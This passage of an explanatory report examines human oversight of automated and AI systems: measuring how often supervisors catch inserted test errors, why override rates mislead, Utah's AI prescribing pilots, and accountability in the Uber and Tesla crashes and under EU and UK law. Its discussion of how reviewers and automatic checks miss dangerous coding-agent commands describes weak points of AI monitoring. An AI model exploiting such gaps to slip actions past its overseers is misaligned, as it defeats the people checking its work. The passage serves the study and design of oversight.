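3. Tell them that test errors will appear at some point, but not when or of what kind.
4. Insert the errors among correct decisions, as rarely as you can afford.
5. Make sure that a missed test error does no harm. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command never ran anything dangerous. With a machine that moves, use a simulator.
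6. Record whether the person overrides each test error and how long it takes from the moment the error becomes visible. Count an override that comes after the window closes as missed.
7. Have experts judge the other overrides without telling them what the user did, by mixing in decisions that users let stand.
8. Ask people who missed an error whether they had noticed it, because the remedy depends on the answer.

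The fourth step takes the most time. Suppose the real system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and a user supervises 200 decisions per shift. The user would see one error every five shifts on average, so a designer would need 1,500 shifts to observe 300 errors. Inserting an error every ten decisions would reduce this to 15 shifts, but people would learn to expect errors and do better in the test than at work.

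A good way to test whether people catch rare errors is to show many people one error each, as Anthropic did. If there aren't enough users for that, a designer can give different groups different error rates, such as one error in 20, 100 and 500 decisions. If people catch a smaller share of errors at one in 500 than at one in 100, they will probably catch an even smaller share in real use, where errors are rarer.

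Measures of how quickly users override should also account for the errors they never override. Suppose that users override 30 of 40 test errors in time, six too late and four not at all. The catch rate is 75%, because the six late overrides don't count. An average delay calculated from the 36 overrides would leave out the four worst cases, so the results should give the share of all 40 errors that users stopped within two seconds, five seconds, ten seconds and so on.

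### Why the override rate misleads

An organisation that runs no such test usually still knows how often people override the system. It can't conclude from a low rate that the system is reliable, or from a high one that people are paying attention, because both the system's errors and the user's affect the rate.

Take a system that is wrong 1% of the time, with an inattentive user who catches 10% of its errors. Another is wrong 0.1% of the time, and its attentive user catches 90%. Both users needlessly stop 0.5% of right decisions. In 100,000 decisions, they would produce these totals:

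| | Less reliable system, inattentive user | More reliable system, attentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions stopped | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 900 | 10 |
| Right decisions stopped | 495 | 500 |
| All overrides | 595 | 590 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The override rates are the same, but one arrangement lets through 90 times as many errors as the other.

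Reviewing the overrides afterwards doesn't help much either. About 17% of them were right in the less reliable system and 15% in the more reliable one, a difference too small to tell the systems apart. The difference is clearer in the decisions that people let stand. If experts checked a random 1,000 of those from each system, they would expect to find about nine errors in the less reliable system and probably none in the other.

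The same problem affects the figures from coding agents. An approval rate of 97% would be excellent if users refused exactly the unsafe commands, but alarming if they refused 3% at random. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous, since fewer overrides after a software update may mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped watching it.

To use the expected-loss formula from earlier, a designer therefore needs separate estimates of the system's error rate, the user's catch rate and the rate of needless overrides. The system makes many correct decisions in ordinary operation, so a few weeks of data are enough to estimate the rate of needless overrides. The catch rate is harder to measure because errors are rare, so the test has to insert errors.

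### How many test errors are enough

Suppose that people catch every test error. They may still have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, the solution is roughly:

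m = 3/n

Even with 30 catches in 30 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 catches in 300 trials. With one miss in n trials, the limit is about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. With two misses, it is about 6.3/n. An exact calculation is better for fewer than about 20 trials, where these approximations overestimate the limit.

The 1% limit holds only if the trials are independent. A designer might get 300 trials by showing 15 errors to each of 20 people. But someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next, so the 300 results contain less information than they would from 300 different people. If the correlation between two trials of the same person is 0.2, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + 14 × 0.2, or 3.8. That leaves about 79 effective trials and raises the limit from 1% to 3.8%.

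The limit also applies only to errors like those in the test. If all 300 were obvious, the result does not show how people respond to subtle ones. Reporting each type of error separately is safer, but the designer then needs enough trials of each.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

The same arithmetic applies to checking an AI system's errors before giving it more freedom. In October 2026, Utah began letting software from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

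Suppose that each patient gets one prescription and the physicians find no errors at all. For the last stage, suppose that they sample 25 prescriptions a week for 40 weeks. At 95% confidence, they could rule out the following error rates:

| Stage | Prescriptions checked so far | Error rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each prescription | 100 | Above 3% |
| Review after the fact | 500 | Above 0.6% |
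| Weekly samples | 1,500 | Above 0.2% |

A perfect first stage is therefore weak evidence. Software that made a mistake for one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100 patients, though less than a 1% chance of making none in 500. Software that harmed one patient in 1,000 would probably pass both stages. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using the cream, but it would not be acceptable for a blood thinner.

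The table's limits also hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they catch only a share d of errors, a run in which they find none rules out only true error rates above 3/(n × d). With a catch rate of 60%, the first-stage limit rises from 3% to 5%. If the physicians were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it would be about 22%. Utah or the company could measure d by mixing a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the physicians' queue during the first stage. The software would withhold these from the pharmacy whatever the physician decided.

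Even a careful physician would miss some errors. If a patient forgets to mention a pregnancy, neither the software nor a physician reading the same answers can detect it. A skin reaction may appear weeks after the review. Someone has to contact the patients later to find these problems.

The physician's power also changes from stage to stage. In the first, nothing happens without the physician's approval. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician objects, so an override can only cut the treatment short. In the last, nobody reviews most prescriptions, and the samples are mainly a way to detect changes in the error rate, which they do slowly. If the error rate rose to 2%, a weekly sample of 25 would have about a 40% chance of containing an error, and four weeks of samples would have about an 87% chance. The company should also restart the count after any substantial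 update, since 500 good prescriptions from an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets software renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can renew that class on its own. After that, they review a sample of about 10%. A run of 250 renewals without an error would be unlikely if the error rate were above 1.2%, and counting each class separately prevents good results in one class from hiding bad results in another. But once physicians review only the sample, they would not see about 90% of the wrong renewals.

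Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

### Giving people some of the work back

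If people miss too many errors in a test, one remedy is to let them do the task by hand from time to time. In the flight simulation described earlier, people monitored better after ten minutes of manual work. The National Academies cite further experiments in which periods of manual work reduced workload, kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills.

In one experiment described in the same review, the time people spent on manual work mainly affected their workload, while their awareness of the situation depended mainly on how much of the task the machine did when it was on. Rotating between manual and automatic control may therefore keep a pilot's skills fresh without making the pilot much more watchful during automatic flight. People are also usually worse than the machine at the routine task, so rotation tends to lower performance. For example, a programmer who writes every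 tenth change by hand will understand the project better but finish less of it.

Another option is to leave people a real decision within the task, as in the weapon-release experiment. This works only if there are few such decisions, because many would become another stream of prompts.

### Inserting test errors during normal work

Organisations can also keep inserting test errors after the system enters service. Airport security already uses software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener about the test. Such tests let the organisation keep measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch, and they give reviewers more practice than real errors alone would. If a reviewer meets one real error a week and the software adds two test errors a day, the reviewer will see 11 errors in a five-day week instead of one.

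The evidence that test errors measure how often people miss mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that they help people catch more. The studies of doctors and coding agents show that test errors reveal misses that usage statistics would not, but neither study tested whether people caught more errors afterwards. It is reasonable to expect that they would, since people miss rare events most, but they might also learn to recognise the tests. The designer should therefore take test errors from the system's real mistakes and replace them often.

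Users may also dismiss a real error as "probably a test". To prevent this, the interface should require the same response to real and test errors, and reveal a test only after the user has responded. Testers should not insert errors where even a correct response is dangerous, such as in an aircraft close to the ground.

### Better alerts and fewer of them

The intensive-care study gives little support for adding explanations, a popular remedy. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. When the recommendation was unsafe, the doctors looked at the AI system's screen more often, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong.

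An alert that directs attention may do more, if it is usually right. Evidence from coding agents suggests reducing the number of approval requests first. Users seem to think carefully about plans, so a designer could ask them to approve one plan and the few actions that go beyond it. Shorter sessions would have limited benefit, since testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

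An automatic check can take over the routine requests. Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, but the company doesn't report how many safe commands it would have blocked in that test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test also shows that a tired reviewer adds little behind such a check. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those (5%), well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people as well. A designer who puts a person behind an automatic check should measure the person's catch rate on the errors that get past the check, not on errors in general.

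People can also ask each other for help. In the intensive-care study, junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). If those requests count as stops, juniors let through about as few unsafe doses as seniors did. Counting them this way assumes that a senior colleague is available, even at night, and would have refused the dose. Colleagues can also persuade people to accept an unsafe decision. When the nurse in the study followed a script and argued for an unsafe dose, two junior doctors who had planned to stop it gave in.

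After choosing a remedy, a designer needs to repeat the test with it in place, preferably with users assigned at random to the old or new design. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the test needs about 80 errors in each group, or about 160 people in total if each person sees only one error.

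## How to assign accountability for an automatic decision

When nobody overrides a wrong automatic decision and it causes harm, three parties may have to answer for it. The end user did not override the decision. The *operator*, the organisation that runs the system, such as an airline or a hospital, set the user's workload and training. The developer built both the system and its override.

Being accountable for harm can mean deserving moral blame, being guilty of a crime, or owing compensation, and one can apply without the others. For example, a company may owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, while someone whose lapse happened to hurt no one may still deserve blame.

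### When a missed override deserves blame

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) sets out four conditions for moral responsibility. The person must be capable of moral choice, have helped cause the harm, have had control and have known enough about what was happening. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that punishment is fair only if the person also had a fair opportunity to do otherwise.

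For a missed override, the conditions most often in doubt are knowledge, control and fair opportunity. How they apply depends on the authority the user held:

| Condition | Full authority | Partial authority |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Could the user have checked this decision and seen that it was wrong? | Did the action look wrong while there was still time to stop it? |
| Control | Did the user have a working control for this action? | Did the user have a working control, and know which tasks the system held? |
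| Fair opportunity | Did the user have time to check decisions as fast as the system made them? | Did the displays and the workload let the user keep an accurate picture of the situation? |

A user with full authority is more accountable, but only if they were able to exercise that authority. If a hospital asks one doctor to check 400 automatic doses an hour, the doctor has nine seconds for each, and the hospital should answer for most of the errors the doctor misses. Under partial authority, the system makes some decisions that the user never sees in advance. The developer should normally answer for the quality of those decisions, and the user only for failing to stop an action that was visibly going wrong.

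A person can still be accountable for harm they did not see coming if their own earlier choice kept them from seeing it. For example, a driver watching a film may not see a pedestrian, but the driver chose to watch the film. Investigators must then apply the conditions for accountability to that earlier choice.

They also need to know roughly what to expect from an ordinary person. The psychologist James Reason recommended a *substitution test*, which asks whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Testing trained users with deliberately inserted errors can partly answer this. If 70% of them miss a certain kind of error, one more miss is strong evidence of a bad design but only weak evidence that the person was careless. People can still be to blame for a common failure, though, if they could easily have avoided it, as with speeding.

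### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what the system did. That person ends up protecting the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Elish argued that people who blame the pilots overlook how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency. In another case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took a light to mean that a valve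 had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The concept of a crumple zone describes who tends to be blamed. It does not show that the person was innocent, and a defence lawyer could apply it to any careless operator. Calling someone a crumple zone is justified only if one of the three conditions failed, for example because the display was misleading or there was too little time.

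### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody may be to blame when an automatic decision causes harm. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, its users cannot control it closely enough, and the machine is not a moral agent, so some harms may have no responsible party. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

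An override closes the gap in accountability only if the person given control can use it. Porter imagines a self-driving car that detects a child late because of the striped shadows of trees. The car prompts its user to take over, but she has too little time to respond, and the car hits the child. Blaming her would be unfair even though she had an override.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied with a broader account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

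- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to be at the controls. An engineer who never operates the machine in service might meet the second condition, but a user who can override the machine without understanding it would not.

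Porter reaches a similar conclusion by treating the use of such a machine as delegation. People who hand a task to a machine remain answerable for what follows, even if they later lose sight of it. These people include the user who switches it on and those who designed and approved it. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk to others.

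These replies are convincing when a company knew the risks and went ahead, but less helpful when hundreds of people each made a small, reasonable choice. Then there may be nobody to blame, as in many accidents that don't involve AI, but the victims still need compensation. Insurance can provide it, and so can strict liability, which makes a producer pay for a defect without proof of negligence.

### Measuring a person's share

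Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. Their measure is the share of the variation in the final action that remains unexplained once we know everything the machine measured, concluded and selected:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, and Y is the machine's data, analysis and choice. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals −Σ p log₂ p for outcomes with probabilities p. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when Y is known. The result is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the machine.

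Suppose that software approves half of all loan applications and rejects the other half, and a clerk reverses 10% of each. The final decisions are still half approvals and half rejections, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the software's choice, the final decision matches it 90% of the time:

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The clerk's share is therefore about 47%. If the clerk reversed only 1% of decisions, it would be about 8%.

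Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system in which a machine and a person both classify objects as targets or harmless. The person makes the final decision and makes the best use of both sources. When both were accurate, and about equally so, the person's share was between 40% and 60%. It fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and was close to zero when the machine was three times as sensitive. A person who weighed the possible mistakes very differently from the machine kept a larger share, up to 40% or 50%, even when the machine was much more sensitive.

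They conclude that a rule requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, because the person who makes the final decision may still contribute almost nothing to it. This is a reason to give users independent information, which is one of the few ways to increase their contribution. It is also a reason for employers not to tell supervisors that they are responsible for everything the machine does.

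However, the measure should not be used to divide blame after an accident, because it averages over many decisions, while a court has to judge one. It also ignores whether the person's changes were right. A clerk who reversed 10% of decisions at random would score 47%, but one who reversed every decision would score zero, because the result could be predicted perfectly from the software's choice. If the software approved everyone, a clerk who rejected one applicant in 1,000 would score 100%, because all the variation in results would come from the clerk.

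The model also assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the machine is. In the weapon example, a system that needs the person's approval to act gets the same score as one that acts unless the person overrides it, because the model assumes the person decides every time and only the required action differs. In practice, a supervisor who is looking elsewhere makes no decision. Because the measure compares only the person with the machine, it cannot divide the machine's share between the developer and the operator.

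### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
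| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised a collision hazard, but held back any braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The system did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

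Uber told investigators that it relied on the driver to intervene in an emergency, but it had not designed the system to warn the driver when emergency braking was needed. The company's rules banned phones, but it seldom checked recordings of its drivers. Some months earlier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one.

Vasquez looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone.

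The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

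Vasquez was partly responsible, not simply a crumple zone, because watching the road was her job and she had working brakes, a steering wheel and time to use them. But Uber could have foreseen that someone alone in a car that usually drove itself would stop watching, and it had removed both the second person and the second braking system. The criminal case was against Vasquez alone, although most of the choices that made her lapse fatal were Uber's.

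### The Tesla verdict in Florida

A Florida jury divided the fault in a similar accident. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls speed, but requires the driver to watch the road. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing nearby with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, and seriously injured him.

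The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound an alarm. McGee had received a message 66 seconds before the crash that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, less time than drivers take on average to resume control.

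McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had been watching. At 62 mph, that is about 11 seconds. He also said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He was plainly at fault under the three conditions.

The case against Tesla concerned what the company knew and could have changed. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after repeated inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then into drive. Tesla recorded these events but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still use it on a two-lane country road.

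The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it did not block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did not use a camera to check that drivers were watching, and did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it.

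Tesla's strongest argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have looked for his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions. These points are weaker against the claim about monitoring, because Tesla had 23 warnings that McGee was misusing Autopilot.

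On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives Tesla's total as $243 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages when a manufacturer met industry standards and someone else was mainly at fault. It cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case.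 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending as of its last update in July 2026.

Even if the verdict survives, the 67/33 split will not bind another jury. Companies can also avoid a verdict by settling. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla did so in September 2026 over a fatal 2023 collision with a parked fire truck.

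### What the law assumes about overrides

Three European laws rest on different assumptions about whether people can use an override.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

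These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, so the EU has to bring the article's requirements into the rules for those sectors.

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a suitable design and a competent person will together produce a working override. It sets no minimum share of errors that the person must catch, and it does not settle who compensates a victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses compensation more fully. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects.

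Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The person affected can therefore seek an override, as can the staff who use the system.

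A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Giving a human the formal power to decide therefore does not avoid Article 22 if the score has in practice already settled the decision.

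Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assumes that people in a self-driving car will not be watching. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is accountable to regulators instead. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car signals them to, after which the protection ends. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

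This removes the unfairness in Porter's example if the car gives its user enough time. It also gives users a reason not to intervene early, since anyone who takes the wheel becomes liable for the driving again. The Act leaves drivers of systems like Autopilot fully responsible, but makes it an offence to market such systems in a way that could lead people to think they are self-driving.

This protection does not yet apply to any car because the authorisation scheme is unfinished. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a June consultation, proposes that self-driving cars be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It does not cover the handover of control to the user, which it leaves to other rules.

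### The records needed to assign fault

Under any of these laws, investigators have to reconstruct what happened between the person and the system. They need four kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | A case that turned on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who held which task | Every function that was on, each change of mode, and who or what caused it | McGee's pedal overrode the speed limit but left the steering automatic |
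| What the user was shown | The exact messages and sounds, including any that failed | At Three Mile Island, the light showed the command and not the valve |
| When | Sensor readings, decisions, alerts and user inputs on a single clock | Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded the alert at 0.2 |
| What could still be done | Which controls worked, and how long each could still prevent harm | The go-around button at Munich had stopped working |

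Most logs are weakest at recording whether the user could have overridden the decision. A log may show that the user pressed nothing for eight seconds, but not that the only useful control was unavailable for seven of them. The developer can avoid this by recording the state of every override control along with the machine's actions.

Records should also separate what the system detected from what it displayed. After an accident, investigators can see every sensor reading and can easily forget that the user could not. A log entry that reads "approved" shows that someone pressed a button, not that they read the message. For a software agent, the log should record the full text of the prompt, how long it was on the screen, the permissions in force and the version of the model.

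A 2026 crash in Texas shows how much such data can settle. A Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the driver said the car was on Autopilot and that the family sued both the driver and Tesla. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. The finding shows that the driver controlled the speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal or whether a better design would have ignored it.

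The company that built the system often holds the evidence that could show its fault. In the Florida case, an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it did not have, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla called its earlier statement a mistake and notes that the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Storing a sealed copy of the data with the operator or an independent body would prevent most such disputes. The Product Liability Directive also gives makers an incentive to disclose evidence, since a court may presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses an order to do so.

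Companies also need to keep the records long enough for later claims. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and generally requires those logs to be kept for at least six months, but the Benavides family sued almost two years after the crash. Companies should therefore keep the log of a serious incident until the legal deadline for claims has passed. They can delete routine logs sooner to protect the privacy of the people they describe.

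Suppose an automatic pump wrongly raises a patient's dose at 14:02 and the harm becomes irreversible at 14:06. If the log shows an alert on the nurse's screen at 14:03, a working stop button and a nurse at the bedside, the nurse has to explain the missed override. If the duty roster shows that the hospital sent the nurse to another ward at 14:00 without a replacement, the hospital has to explain it. If the pump did not show the new dose until 14:07, nobody on the ward could have stopped it in time, and the developer has to answer for both the wrong dose and the delay in showing it.
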